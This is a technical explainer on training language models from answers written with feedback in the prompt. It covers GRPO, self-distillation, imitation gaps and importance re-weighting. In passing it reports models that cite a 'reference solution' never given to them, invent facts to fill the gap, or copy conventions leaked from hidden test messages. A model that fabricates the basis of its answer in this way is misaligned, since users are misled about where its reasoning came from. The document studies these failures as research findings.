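# Distribution Shift and Importance Re-weighting When Feedback Is Removed From a Language Model's Prompt

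## The same model with and without feedback in its prompt

A large language model often writes a better answer when a user adds feedback to its prompt, such as a critique of an earlier attempt, a hint or an error message. Most users, though, want a good answer without giving feedback first. Developers therefore collect answers that the model wrote with feedback in its prompt, and train the model to write similar answers from the original prompt alone.

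The improved answers come from the model's probability distribution with feedback in the prompt, but the developers want to improve its distribution without feedback. This mismatch is called distribution shift. A standard correction is importance re-weighting, which weights each sample by its probability under the distribution of interest divided by its probability under the distribution that produced it.

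### One exchange

*Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback* (Song, Chen and colleagues, 2026) includes an example from a puzzle called Shortest Path. The prompt shows a small grid with a start cell, a destination, open cells and obstacles. It asks for the shortest sequence of moves, or the word "infeasible" if no path exists. The model, partway through its training, answered "infeasible". A much larger model, acting as judge, then wrote that the first attempt had stopped too early, because a move down from the second cell of the top row was open. Its critique also listed every cell on the way to the destination, so the revision needed little more than copying. With this critique in its prompt, the model correctly answered "right, down, down, down".

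The extended prompt x₁ combines the original prompt x₀, the first answer y₀ and the critique c₀, and the model responds to it with a revised answer y₁. Song and colleagues also include an instruction in x₁ to write a fresh solution that mentions neither the critique nor the first answer, so that y₁ can serve as an answer to x₀.

In reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and reward, a policy is a rule that assigns a probability to every possible response in a given situation. For a language model, π(y | x) is the probability of answer y given prompt x. The same weights give two distributions over answers to the same puzzle, depending on whether the prompt includes feedback. The feedback-free policy, π(· | x₀), also called "the unassisted model", is the distribution given only the original prompt, x₀. The feedback-conditioned policy, π(· | x₁), is the distribution given the prompt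 with feedback, x₁. A rollout is one complete answer sampled during training.

Language models write one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time, and each token's probability depends on the prompt and on the tokens before it. The probability of a whole answer with tokens w₁ to wₙ is therefore a product:

π(y | x) = π(w₁ | x) × π(w₂ | x, w₁) × … × π(wₙ | x, w₁, …, wₙ₋₁)

Suppose, as an invented example, that the answer "right, down, down, down" takes four tokens. Without the critique, the model strongly favours "infeasible", so "right" has a probability of only 0.05 as the first token, and the next three tokens have probabilities of 0.8, 0.9 and 0.9. The whole answer therefore has a probability of about 0.03, the product of the four. With the critique, the four probabilities might be 0.9, 0.95, 0.95 and 0.95, which multiply to about 0.77. Nearly all of the difference comes from the first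 token. Real answers include pages of reasoning and run to hundreds of tokens, so their probabilities are far smaller.

### How training moves the probabilities

A reward R(x₀, y) scores an answer, typically 1 for correct and 0 for wrong. In the two-turn setting the score always refers to the original prompt, for y₁ as well as for y₀. Training then adjusts the weights to raise the average reward J, and the direction in which to move them is the policy gradient:

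∇J = E[ R(x₀, y) ∇ log π(y | x₀) ], with y sampled from π(· | x₀)

In practice, the developer samples answers, scores them, and adjusts the weights so that the rewarded answers become more likely. The formula requires the answers to come from the same policy whose probability appears inside the logarithm. An answer sampled from π(· | x₁) does not meet this requirement.

Estimates of this gradient are noisy, and subtracting a baseline b from the reward R reduces the noise. The baseline is a reference reward, such as the average for the prompt, and the difference A = R − b is the advantage. Answers with rewards above the baseline become more likely, and those with rewards below it become less likely. If b does not depend on the sampled answer, subtracting it leaves the average gradient unchanged, because probabilities sum to 1 and the subtracted term b ∇ log π(y | x₀) therefore averages to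 zero.

Most of the experiments on feedback use Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which Shao, Wang and colleagues (2024) introduced in *DeepSeekMath*. Its predecessor, Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), trains a second network to predict the expected reward. GRPO omits that network and samples a group of answers to one prompt. It computes each answer's advantage by subtracting the group's mean reward from the answer's reward and dividing by the group's standard deviation. If correct answers receive a reward of 1 and wrong ones 0, and two answers in a group of eight are correct, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. Each correct answer then has an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one −0.58.

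If all eight are wrong, every advantage is zero and the prompt contributes nothing. This is common on hard tasks. Before training, the model that Song and colleagues used solved 3.4% of Shortest Path puzzles. At that rate, at least three quarters of their groups of eight would contain no correct answer (0.966⁸ ≈ 0.76). Much of the appeal of feedback is that a critique may produce a correct answer where plain sampling finds none.

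GRPO takes several update steps from one batch of rollouts, and after the first step the weights no longer match those that produced the batch. For each token the method therefore computes a ratio ρ, the token's probability under the current weights divided by its probability under the sampling weights. The objective for that token is

min( ρA, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) A )

where clip replaces any ρ outside the range by the nearer limit. Take ε = 0.2 and a token that had probability 0.50 when the model sampled it. If the answer was correct, the objective rewards a rise to 0.60 and then goes flat. If the answer was wrong, it goes flat once the probability has dropped to 0.40. Clipping acts only in the direction of the intended change: a token from a correct answer whose probability has slipped to 0.30 still has its full gradient upward. Both probabilities in ρ use the same prompt and different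 weights. In a ratio between the model with feedback and the model without it, the weights are the same and the prompt differs.

GRPO as Shao and colleagues define it has one more term, a penalty on the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the trained policy and a fixed reference policy. KL divergence measures how far one distribution P lies from another, Q:

D(P ‖ Q) = Σ P(y) log( P(y) / Q(y) )

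The divergence is zero when the two distributions agree, and it is not symmetric. If the only outcomes are "correct route" and "anything else", with probabilities of 0.77 and 0.23 with the critique and 0.03 and 0.97 without it, the divergence is 2.17 from the first pair to the second and 1.30 from the second to the first (using natural logarithms). The penalty keeps a model near its starting point. Some later systems, including the mathematics agent in *AgentMath* (2025), drop it to encourage exploration. Song and colleagues also set it to zero.

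### Two objectives

A developer with access to critiques can aim at either of two quantities. One is the total reward over an exchange of H turns, where turn h ends with answer yₕ:

J_multi = E[ R(x₀, y₀) + R(x₀, y₁) + … + R(x₀, y_{H−1}) ]

The other is the reward of the first answer alone:

J_single = E[ R(x₀, y) ], with y sampled from π(· | x₀)

Maximizing J_multi may not improve J_single, even though J_multi includes the first answer. Song and colleagues normally end the exchange once an answer is correct, so with two turns the expected total is p + (1 − p)q, where p is the success rate of first answers and q is the success rate of revisions to wrong answers. The better the model is at using critiques, the less a higher p adds to this total. At q = 0.9, raising p from 0.4 to 0.5 increases the total only from 0.94 to 0.95.

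Developers can design the reward to restore the pressure to answer correctly on the first turn. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *A Simple "Try Again" Can Elicit Multi-turn LLM Reasoning*, shrink the reward for a correct answer with every further turn. *MusaCoder* (2026), which describes training a model to write code for graphics processors, ties the reward for the whole exchange to the first turn's score, out of concern that rewarding the best turn would lower first-turn quality. By contrast, Chung, Du and Fu (2025), in *Learning from Failures in Multi-Attempt Reinforcement Learning*, do not reduce the reward for late successes, so that the model can explore in its early attempts.

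### First answers after multi-turn training

Song and colleagues trained the same model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, with GRPO on each objective. A 235-billion-parameter model wrote the critiques for the multi-turn runs. Besides Shortest Path, the puzzles were Knights and Knaves (work out who lies from what the characters say) and Binary Matrix (find the distance from each cell of a grid to the nearest zero). MATH500 and AIME24 are sets of competition problems, and their rows below show results after training on a problem collection called DAPO. The figures are the share of correct answers.

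| Task | First answer, before training | First answer, single-turn GRPO | First answer, multi-turn GRPO | Revised answer, multi-turn GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knights and Knaves | 0.058 | 0.373 | 0.352 | 0.636 |
| Shortest Path | 0.034 | 0.385 | 0.384 | 0.836 |
| Binary Matrix | 0.001 | 0.125 | 0.950 | 0.978 |
| MATH500 | 0.376 | 0.526 | 0.523 | 0.692 |
| AIME24 | 0.025 | 0.058 | 0.025 | 0.142 |

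Training with critiques did not improve the first answer on Knights and Knaves or Shortest Path. The 0.021 gap on Knights and Knaves is about four puzzles in a test set of 200, too few to conclude that multi-turn training is harmful. Revision did improve a great deal. On Shortest Path, the original model scored 0.034 both before and after a critique, so the trained model's ability to use critiques on this task came almost entirely from training.

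Another experiment supports the same reading. When Song and colleagues replaced the critiques with a bare statement that the previous answer was correct or incorrect, first-answer accuracy on Knights and Knaves under multi-turn GRPO hardly changed. The unassisted model had therefore learned little from the content of the full critiques. Song and colleagues address this by training the unassisted model directly on the revised answers.

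Binary Matrix is a large exception, with accuracy rising from 0.125 to 0.950. Song and colleagues do not explain the rise. Practice at revising may carry over to first answers, since both policies share one set of weights and a single general procedure solves every Binary Matrix puzzle. Single-turn GRPO might also have had very little to learn from at a starting accuracy of 0.001, although the starting model's revised answers were no better (also 0.001). The result does show that multi-turn training can improve first answers.

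Other groups have also found that models with similar accuracy on first answers can differ in how much they improve on later attempts. Klissarov, Cook and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Interactive In-Context Learning from Natural Language Feedback*, trained Google's Gemma 3 12B on mathematics with hints from a teacher model that had the reference solution. Ordinary single-turn training matched this method on the first answer, but the model trained with hints increasingly outperformed the single-turn model over later turns. In Chung and colleagues' experiment, a second attempt raised accuracy from 45.6% to 52.5% after multi-attempt training, but only from 42.3% to 43.2% after single-turn training. Their multi-attempt model was also slightly more accurate on first attempts overall, but not on every benchmark. It solved two more of the 30 AIME questions but scored lower on MATH500 (73.4%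 against 75.4%).

Liu and colleagues studied the opposite case, in which a model trained on single turns has to revise its answers. In about 70% of the cases it failed, their model gave the same wrong answer five times in a row, so they called such models "effective solvers but poor revisers". Training with a plain "try again" after each error removed much of this repetition and maintained or improved first-answer accuracy.

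The clearest case of harm comes from agents, models that act over many steps in an environment. In *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?*, Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2026) tracked training on a multi-turn coding task. The reward for whole exchanges rose by 0.331 while the average score of individual steps fell by 0.097. With the full ten turns, GRPO raised the share of problems that Qwen3-4B solved within eight tries from 48.3% to 59.0%, but with a quarter of the turns it lowered the share from 34.0% to 29.2%. The trained agent was better at recovering from mistakes but needed extra turns to do so. When Zhu and colleagues varied the number of permitted turns during training, the share solved with a quarter of the turns rose to 38.1%, which suggests that the choice of objective had caused much of the decline. A quarter of ten turns still allows more than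 one answer, so these results are only loosely comparable with those of Song and colleagues.

### When the feedback is still there at test time

This matters little for some tasks because feedback is still available after training. A programming assistant can run a compiler or unit tests while it serves a user, just as it did in training. The survey *The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning* (Tayal, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) describes a coding agent that writes a patch, runs the tests, reads the error messages and revises. J_multi then fairly describes what the user wants, provided the agent has enough turns and can undo its early mistakes. Song and colleagues set this case aside and study the kind of critiques people write, which are usually absent when the model is in use.

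### Context distillation

Researchers tried to keep a prompt's effect without its text before the work on critiques. Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021), in *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, introduced "context distillation" to replace a 4,600-word prompt of sample conversations that made a model more helpful. They trained a copy of the model, without the prompt C, to minimise the KL divergence D( p₀(X | C) ‖ p(X) ) from the original model with the prompt. Training on the prompt's own text has a different effect. A model with the numbers 1 to 63 in its prompt predicts 64 next, whereas a model fine-tuned on that list only assigns higher probability to such lists. Snell, Klein and Zhong (2022), in *Learning by Distilling Context*, let the model reason on a scratch-pad under a detailed prompt, kept only the final answer, and trained the same model to give that answer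 directly from a shorter prompt. *On-Policy Context Distillation for Language Models* (2026) instead has the model without the context write the training answers, and trains it to bring its probabilities closer to those of the model with the context. *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback* (2026) applies distillation to a grading model that has an expert's comments in its prompt, and discards any output that mentions them. In the original method, C is one fixed text, so a model can learn its effect once and apply it everywhere. A critique c₀ concerns a single y₀, and much of it may not be useful elsewhere. For example, the list of cells in the Shortest Path exchange fits only one grid.

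## What changes when the feedback is removed

Removing a critique changes the prompt from x₁ to x₀ but does not change the weights θ. The distribution shift is the difference between π_θ(· | x₁) and π_θ(· | x₀). In the invented Shortest Path numbers above, the probability of the correct route falls from 0.77 to 0.03.

Critiques and hints are kinds of privileged information, meaning anything the model can see in training but not at test time. *Diagnosing On-Policy Self-Distillation for Reasoning Language Models* (2026) describes such information as a "context-induced distributional intervention".

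Much of the evidence on this shift comes from on-policy self-distillation, which *One Symptom, Three Levers* (Robert and Qader, 2026) reviews for mathematical reasoning. It works like the on-policy context distillation described above, with a hint or a full solution as the context. The unassisted model, called the student, writes the answers. The same model with the added context, called the self-teacher, only supplies next-token probabilities for the student to match. *What Does Privileged Information Add to On-Policy Self-Distillation?* (Zhang, Chow and colleagues, 2026) points out that if the self-teacher had the same prompt, settings and weights as the student, the loss would start at zero.

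Developers often change more than the hint. Many let the self-teacher use a long "thinking" mode while the student answers directly. Hossain, Kousar and Tourni (2026), in *Overcoming Scaling Limits in On-Policy Self-Distillation for LLM Reasoning*, broke down the divergence between self-teacher and student for a 1.7-billion-parameter model. The thinking-mode template accounted for 55.0% of it, the instructions around the reference solution for 15.4%, and the solution itself for 29.6%. At 4 billion parameters, the solution's share was 17.3%. Zhang and colleagues found a similar pattern in training results. Their 1.7-billion-parameter student gained 1.80 percentage points from a self-teacher with no reference, 1.67 points when the reference was the answer to a different problem, and 3.10 points when it was a polished solution. A large gap between the two distributions is therefore weak evidence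 that the hint contained anything useful.

### Covariate shift, policy lag and numerical mismatch

Three other mismatches occur in the same training systems, and importance ratios appear in the discussion of all of them.

| Mismatch | What differs | What stays the same |
|---|---|---|
| Removed feedback | The prompt | Weights and software |
| Covariate shift | How often each input occurs | The correct output for each input |
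| Policy lag | The weights | Prompt and software |
| Numerical mismatch | The software or its precision | Prompt and weights |

In covariate shift, the textbook case in statistics, the inputs change but the right answer to any given input does not, as when a model trained on small grids is used on large ones. It also occurs within a single answer from a language model. A model trained only to continue a teacher's correct text must continue its own text at test time, including its mistakes, and it tends to drift further off course after each one. Robert and Qader use the usual name for this, exposure bias. On-policy training largely removes it, because the student trains on text it wrote itself, but the hint is still missing at test time.

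Removing the feedback changes the distribution over answers to the fixed puzzle x₀, which is the change that matters to a developer who wants a good answer to that puzzle. The removal is also a covariate shift if the whole prompt is treated as the input, because prompts with critiques have become rare, but this description doesn't help the developer much.

GRPO uses the ratio ρ to correct for policy lag by comparing new weights with slightly older ones on the same prompt. Sampling fresh answers after every update eliminates this lag but not the shift from removing feedback, since the newest weights also behave differently with a critique than without one. Removing feedback can also cause a much larger shift. In the Shortest Path example, removing the critique lowers the first token's probability by a factor of 18, from 0.9 to 0.05, whereas GRPO's clipping removes the incentive to change a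 token's probability by more than about 20% in one round of updates.

Numerical mismatch arises because developers usually generate answers with software built for speed and compute gradients with different software. The two programs round numbers and order additions differently, so they give slightly different probabilities for the same token even when the weights and prompt are identical. The remedy is an engineering change, such as using the same precision in both programs. All these mismatches can affect a single answer, for example when a model with slightly old weights generates it in fast inference software with a critique in the prompt.

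### Two ways for an answer to fail

An answer written with feedback may mention text that the user never supplied. *Self-Distilled RLVR* (Yang, Qin and colleagues, 2026), whose title refers to reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, includes an example from a model after self-distillation on reference solutions. The model was asked whether a sample mean lay within a dollar of the population mean. The prompt contained no reference solution, but the model assumed that the sample had nine prices because "the reference solution uses 9 values". It later doubted its own calculation because the same imaginary solution "says 'No'". Instructions not to mention the feedback, or filters for telltale phrases, can reduce this most visible form of leakage.

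Other answers never mention the feedback but still depend on it. Suppose a user asks for a function that lists a shop's customers by how much they spent, without saying how to order ties. The developer's hidden test requires tied customers to be in alphabetical order. The first attempt leaves them in order of entry and fails, and the error message shows the correct list. With that message in its prompt, the model sorts ties alphabetically and passes. The new code looks ordinary, so a filter for suspicious phrases would not catch it. But nothing in the original request favours alphabetical order, and another developer's test might require order of entry.

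The two failures can also occur together. In Yang and colleagues' example of the nine prices, the model both cited the missing solution and made up a fact to fill the gap, so removing the citation would have left the invented fact in place. *Privileged Information Does Not Guarantee Privileged Guidance* (2026) reports that when models answered difficult mathematics problems correctly with a hidden solution, they often used it directly instead of reasoning independently.

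### What a student learns from a teacher with a hint

Suppose a self-teacher sees a hint r and the student does not. For a given prompt, and a given beginning of the answer, the hint takes the value r with probability P(r). The self-teacher's next-token distribution is q(v | r), where v is a token, and the student's is p(v). The student has to use the same p whatever the hint was. Its average loss is

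L(p) = Σ_r P(r) D( q(· | r) ‖ p )

where D is the KL divergence. Let q̄ be the self-teacher's distribution averaged over hints:

q̄(v) = Σ_r P(r) q(v | r)

The next step is to multiply and divide by q̄ inside the logarithm of the divergence:

log( q(v | r) / p(v) ) = log( q(v | r) / q̄(v) ) + log( q̄(v) / p(v) )

The last term does not contain r, so averaging it over hints simply replaces q(v | r) with q̄(v). The loss becomes

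L(p) = Σ_r P(r) D( q(· | r) ‖ q̄ ) + D( q̄ ‖ p )

The student can bring D( q̄ ‖ p ) to zero by setting p = q̄, so the best it can do is copy the self-teacher's average behaviour over all the hints it might have been given. The remaining sum does not involve p, so training cannot reduce it. It equals the conditional mutual information I(Y; R | X), which measures how much the hint R would improve a prediction of the next token Y, given the prompt X and the answer so far.

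In their work on agents that navigate simulated worlds, *Bridging the Imitation Gap by Adaptive Insubordination*, Weihs, Jain et al. (2020) proved that the student learns the average. Yang et al. and Hossain et al. derive the same result for language models, along with the remaining loss.

In the customer list, let A be code that sorts ties alphabetically and B code that keeps the order of entry. Half of the hidden tests expect A and half expect B, and the requests look identical. With an error message in its prompt, the self-teacher puts 0.99 on whichever version the test expects. The average is 0.5 for each, so the student ends at 50/50. Its remaining loss is

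0.99 × log(0.99 / 0.5) + 0.01 × log(0.01 / 0.5) = 0.637 nats

The self-teacher passes 99% of the tests, while its perfectly trained student passes half. Putting most of the student's probability on one version would not reduce the loss. A student that put 0.99 on A would have no loss when the hint was A but a loss of 4.50 nats when it was B, for an average of 2.25 nats. A nat is the unit of information when the logarithm is natural.

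The result depends on how well the request predicts the hint:

| Share of tests that expect A | Student's probability of A | Remaining loss (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.637 |
| 0.90 | 0.89 | 0.286 |
| 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.041 |
| 1.00 | 0.99 | 0 |

In the bottom row, the tests always require alphabetical order. The student then learns the convention and applies it without any hint, which is what the developer wanted.

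The averaged student is also less certain than its teacher. Hossain and colleagues show that the student's entropy, which measures how spread out its distribution is, is never lower than the self-teacher's average entropy. In the 50/50 case, the self-teacher's entropy is 0.056 nats and the student's is 0.693, a difference of 0.637 again.

These formulas assume the forward KL divergence, from self-teacher to student. Some methods use the reverse, from student to self-teacher. The best student is then a normalised geometric mean of the self-teacher's distributions instead of the ordinary average. In the symmetrical example this is still 50/50, but the remaining loss is 1.61 nats, which is not the mutual information. *DemoPSD* (Li, Shi and colleagues, 2026) writes its baseline's loss in the reverse direction but cites the mutual information as the irreducible part, which is strictly the figure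 for the forward loss.

A further identity, from Feng, Feng and Chen (2026), in *PAST*, is useful for judging whether a teacher has anything to offer. They split the expected divergence from the self-teacher to the student's current distribution p₀ into two parts:

(expected divergence from self-teacher to p₀) = I(Y; R | X) + D( q̄ ‖ p₀ )

Training can change the student only through D( q̄ ‖ p₀ ). If the student in the tie-breaking example starts at 50/50, the whole 0.637 nats is mutual information, and training leaves the student unchanged. In contrast, suppose the answer to a mathematics question is A and the student initially gives A a probability of 0.2. The self-teacher, which has the answer in its prompt, gives A a probability of 0.99. The divergence is 1.54 nats, and training can in principle remove all of it, because the hint for this question is always A.

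### A lighthouse and some doors

In the tie-breaking example, 50/50 is also the best an unassisted model can do. Weihs and colleagues constructed cases in which imitation leaves the student well below the best it could do unassisted. They use the term "imitation gap" for the difference between the teacher's policy and what the student learns by imitating it.

The lighthouse example takes place on a line of cells numbered from −N to N. The agent starts at 0, and the goal is at one of the two ends with equal probability. The teacher knows which end and walks straight there, but the student sees only nearby cells. A sensible student would pick a direction and walk until it saw the end of the line, then turn around if the goal was not there. A student that imitates the teacher learns a much worse strategy. In the middle of the line, half of the teacher's demonstrations go left and half go right,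 so the student moves left or right at random at every step. It heads for the goal only once it has seen one of the ends.

When N = 10 and the student can see one cell ahead, the teacher always needs 10 steps. The sensible student needs 9 steps to see an end and then 10 more on average, for a total of 19. A random walk takes 81 steps on average to get 9 cells from its starting point, so the imitator needs about 91. The missing information adds 9 steps, and averaging the teacher's actions adds another 72.

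In Weihs and colleagues' "Poisoned Doors", one door opens with a long secret code and always gives a reward of 1. The other doors need no code. Each time, one of them, chosen at random, gives 2 and the rest give −2. The teacher knows which door gives 2 and opens it. A student that imitates the teacher without this knowledge picks an uncoded door at random, and with four doors in total it earns −2/3 on average. The student could earn 1 by learning the code, but the teacher can always get 2 and so never enters it. Weihs and colleagues add that training on rewards after such imitation is strictly worse than training on rewards from the start, because the student first has to unlearn its habit and then find the code by chance.

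*A Bayesian Solution To The Imitation Gap* (Vuorio, Fellows and colleagues, 2024) illustrates the same difficulty with an old puzzle about two doors, one hiding gold (a reward of 10) and the other a tiger (−100). The agent can listen before choosing, which reduces its reward by 1. The expert already knows where the tiger is and never listens, so a naive imitator also chooses without listening and averages −45. An agent that listens first gets 9 if its hearing is perfect. (Both figures ignore discounting for delay.) For a language model, the equivalent of listening would be asking the user how to order tied customers. A self-teacher that has already seen the error message has no reason to ask, so its probabilities don't encourage the student to ask either.

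### A perfect teacher that transfers nothing

Feng and colleagues construct a teacher that succeeds every time and teaches its student nothing. An answer is a string of T bits and is correct if all the bits are the same. The student chooses each bit independently, with equal probability of 0 or 1, so its success rate is 2 × (1/2)ᵀ, or about 0.2% for ten bits.

The teacher's privileged information is the student's complete answer, including the last bit, and the teacher puts all its probability on that last bit at every position. If it generated its own answer, it would produce either all zeros or all ones, and would always be correct. But its targets give the student nothing to learn, even though the mutual information is log 2 (0.693 nats) at every position. At any position in the student's string, the last bit is still an independent coin toss, so the teacher's target is 0 half of the time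 and 1 half of the time, which averages to the student's existing 50/50.

The failure in this example comes from combining this kind of hint with targets on the student's own text, not from a lack of information about the task. A student that always wrote zeros would be right every time without any hint. The same teacher could also teach the task by writing complete answers for the student to copy. The student would see only strings of zeros and strings of ones, so it would learn to choose the first bit at random and then repeat it, which always succeeds. The first bit of a string reveals the hint if the teacher wrote it, but a beginning written by the student reveals nothing about the hint.

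Feng and colleagues constructed this extreme example as a proof, not as a model of ordinary training. It shows that a self-teacher's high accuracy does not guarantee any improvement in the student. They also prove that the benefit does transfer to the student if the self-teacher's changes to the next token, averaged over hints, make success more likely when the unassisted model finishes the answer.

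### Does the prompt determine the hint?

Yang and colleagues base a general argument against self-distillation on the mutual information. They say that it is strictly positive, that the student "can never eliminate" it "regardless of its capacity", and that it is the source of leakage. On their account, the gradient from each training example has one part common to all hints and another specific to that example's hint. The hint-specific part averages to zero over hints, but it need not cancel within the small batches used in training. Early on, the common part dominates and the student improves. Later, the common part shrinks, and the hint-specific part pushes the weights toward a mapping from questions to hints.

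All of this assumes that the hint is still uncertain once the question is known. Yang and colleagues defend this assumption by noting that a question usually has several valid lines of reasoning. For data sets with only one solution per question, they argue that the solution should still count as uncertain because the student can neither see it nor derive it from the question.

That defence does not work for the theorem as stated. Mutual information is a property of the joint distribution of questions, hints and tokens, so it does not depend on what a student is able to work out. If the question determines the hint, so that r = f(x), then P(r | x) puts all its weight on one value. The average q̄ is then the self-teacher's distribution with the hint f(x), and the mutual information is zero. A student with enough capacity could match the self-teacher perfectly by computing f(x). A mathematics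 question with one correct answer determines that answer, just as a Shortest Path grid determines which cells are open. Li and colleagues repeat the claim of an irreducible gap while allowing the hint to be the correct answer, which is the case where the claim is least plausible.

The mechanism that Yang and colleagues propose for leakage also fits poorly with their premise. If hints were random given the question, there would be no stable mapping from questions to hints for the weights to encode. A training set with one solution per question does contain such a mapping, and the student can memorise it. The hint-specific push never averages out because each question always comes with the same solution. The danger is real, but it comes from memorising training data and requires the mutual information in that data set to be zero.

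The experiments used full reasoning traces from a much larger model. The premise is more reasonable for these, because another run of the larger model would have produced different wording and sometimes a different method. But this uncertainty may do no harm. Suppose that half of the traces solve a pair of equations by substitution and half by elimination, and that the self-teacher assigns probability 0.99 to starting with whichever method it was shown. The remaining loss is 0.637 nats, the same as in the tie-breaking example, where the student failed half of the tests. But because both methods work, the student can pick either one and still get every answer right. The mutual information is therefore a poor guide to how much accuracy the student loses.

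Yang and colleagues' main empirical support is that the divergence between self-teacher and student fell briefly and then levelled off near its initial value, whereas it fell steadily with an external teacher that saw no hidden solution. A lower bound set by mutual information would produce this pattern, but so would a hint that the student could in principle derive but had not learned to within 100 training steps. In their equations, the self-teacher also shares the student's changing weights, and a teacher that changes during training can keep the divergence from falling.

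Much of the argument holds. The decomposition of the loss is correct for the forward divergence, and it describes a real limit wherever the hint contains something the prompt leaves open, such as a user's unstated preference or a test's arbitrary convention. The observed leakage is real, whatever its cause, and so is the early peak in accuracy. But the claim that the barrier exists for every kind of hint and for a student of any capacity does not hold. The proposed remedy, which uses the self-teacher only to adjust the size of each token's update, does not depend on that claim.

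### Missing information and missing ability

Yang and colleagues' remark about what the student can derive does point to something important, and a different theory gives it a precise form. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, define information relative to a family V of predictors, such as all the functions that a network of a certain size can compute. Uncertainty about Y given X becomes the lowest average log loss that any member of V can achieve:

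H_V(Y | X) = min over f in V of E[ −log f(Y | X) ]

The usable information in X is the amount by which X reduces this uncertainty. If V contains every possible function, it equals ordinary mutual information. Xu and colleagues illustrate the difference with an encrypted message whose public key is known. Anyone with unlimited computing power could recover the original text, so by the ordinary measure the encrypted message is as informative as the original. But a reader with realistic computing power gets almost no usable information from it until someone decrypts it.

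*Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) gives the conditional version, which is the information usable beyond what another variable already provides. For hints, this is H_V(Y | X) − H_V(Y | X, R). For example, suppose a model that cannot multiply large numbers is asked "What is 4,817 × 3,926?" It can do no better than assign probability 0.1 to each possible value of one of the product's middle digits. If the prompt includes the product, the model is certain of the digit. The ordinary conditional mutual information is zero because the question determines every digit, but the usable information in the hint is log 10, or 2.30 nats.

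This quantity depends on what the model can compute, so it is not a fixed lower bound. It may be smaller for a larger model, or for the same model with more room to reason. Training may also reduce it, although the training loss alone does not show how. A student can bring its training loss on multiplication questions to zero by learning to multiply or by memorising the products in the training set, and only testing it on new questions can distinguish the two.

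Research on robot control makes the same distinction between missing information and missing ability. *To Distill or Decide?* (Song, Rohatgi and colleagues, 2025) studies students that imitate an expert with access to a simulator's hidden state, such as the exact velocity of a walking robot. It bounds how much worse the student can do than the expert by the sum of two terms. The first, the decodability error, measures missing information as the uncertainty a perfect reasoner would still have about the hidden state after seeing everything the student has seen. It is 0.5 at the start of the lighthouse example and zero when the observations determine the hidden state. The second term measures missing ability as the distance between the student's beliefs and the perfect reasoner's. In the paper's experiments, imitation became less competitive with ordinary reinforcement learning as more random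 noise was added to the robot's movements, which makes the hidden state harder to infer. *Provable Partially Observable Reinforcement Learning with Privileged Information* (2024) proves that imitating such an expert is efficient when the observations do determine the hidden state.

Robert and Qader draw a similar rule from robotics for choosing hints: privileged information is safe if the student can reconstruct it from what it sees at test time, and harmful if the student has to presuppose or memorise it. Their example of success is *Learning by Cheating*, in which a driving agent with only a camera imitated one that knew the exact layout of the road, which could be recovered from the camera image. They rank the final answer to a mathematics problem as the riskiest hint, arguing that the student cannot reconstruct it. This holds only for a student that cannot solve the problem, so the ranking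 depends on the model as well as the hint.

Missing ability appears to be a larger obstacle in mathematics than missing information. Zhang and colleagues selected problems that their 1.7-billion-parameter model had failed in all four of its direct attempts. With thinking enabled, the same model solved 62% of them without any hint, so those questions already contained the information needed to solve them.

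Hossain and colleagues made the other measurement by cutting off the student's failed solutions at various points and letting the model continue with or without the reference solution. The 1.7-billion-parameter model reached the correct answer in 37% of continuations on its own and 77% with the reference. The 4-billion-parameter model did so in 50% and 67%, so the advantage of the reference fell from 40 points to 17. Information that was absent from the question would not become easier to do without as the model grew. However, the comparison is not clean, because part of the narrowing came from the larger model doing worse with the reference. Each model was also continuing its own failed solutions, and the larger model's failures were probably on harder problems.

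A developer can often tell the two cases apart before training. If a stronger model, or the same model with more time to reason, can produce the improved answer from x₀ alone, then x₀ contains enough information and training can improve the student's answers. If experts who see only x₀ would disagree about the answer, as they would about the order of tied customers, the student can at best learn how often users want each version. To do better, it has to ask the user or cover both possibilities in its answer.

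## The importance ratio between the two prompts

Even when the original prompt contains everything needed for a good answer, a model with a critique in its prompt will write some answers that it could plausibly have written unaided and others that it almost never would. The importance ratio separates the two. For an answer y written with feedback, it is

w(y) = π(y | x₀) / π(y | x₁)

The developer can easily obtain both probabilities by running the finished answer through the model twice, once after each prompt, and recording the probability of every token.

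### The identity

Multiply each answer's reward by w(y) and average over answers sampled with feedback:

E[ w(y) R(x₀, y) ] = Σ_y π(y | x₁) × ( π(y | x₀) / π(y | x₁) ) × R(x₀, y) = Σ_y π(y | x₀) R(x₀, y)

The two copies of π(y | x₁) cancel, which leaves the average reward of answers sampled without feedback. This is J_single for the prompt x₀, even though every sample came from the prompt x₁. The same cancellation works for the policy gradient:

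E[ w(y) R(x₀, y) ∇ log π(y | x₀) ] = ∇J_single, with y sampled from π(· | x₁)

Song and colleagues derive both results for revised answers. Each critique produces a different x₁, but the identity holds for every critique, so it also holds on average over critiques.

The cancellation requires the support condition: π(y | x₁) must be above zero for every answer that π(· | x₀) can produce. If a critique ruled out recursive solutions completely, we could not learn how well the unassisted model does with recursion from any number of samples, and the weighted average would omit those answers. Answers that only the feedback-conditioned policy can produce are harmless because they get a weight of zero.

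A language model's output layer gives every token a nonzero probability, so the support condition normally holds. Developers break it when they sample only from the most likely tokens, which sets the probability of all other tokens to zero. Even when the condition holds, an answer with a one-in-a-billion chance under x₁ will almost certainly not appear in training.

For a whole answer, w(y) is the product of one ratio per token. In the invented Shortest Path example, the four tokens of "right, down, down, down" have ratios of 0.056, 0.84, 0.95 and 0.95, which multiply to 0.042. The exact gradient gives all four tokens the weight 0.042. Most training software instead weights each token by its own ratio, so the first token would get 0.056 and the last 0.95. Song and colleagues describe such a token-level objective as a first-order approximation, which replaces the product with 1 plus the sum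 of the log-ratios. The approximation is accurate when the log-ratios are close to zero. Here they sum to −3.17, so it gives −2.17, but the true weight is 0.042.

### Three answers

Suppose a model can give only three answers to a question. Answer A is correct, and its reasoning follows from the question. Answer B is also correct but relies on the critique, for instance by using a fact that appears only there. Answer C is wrong.

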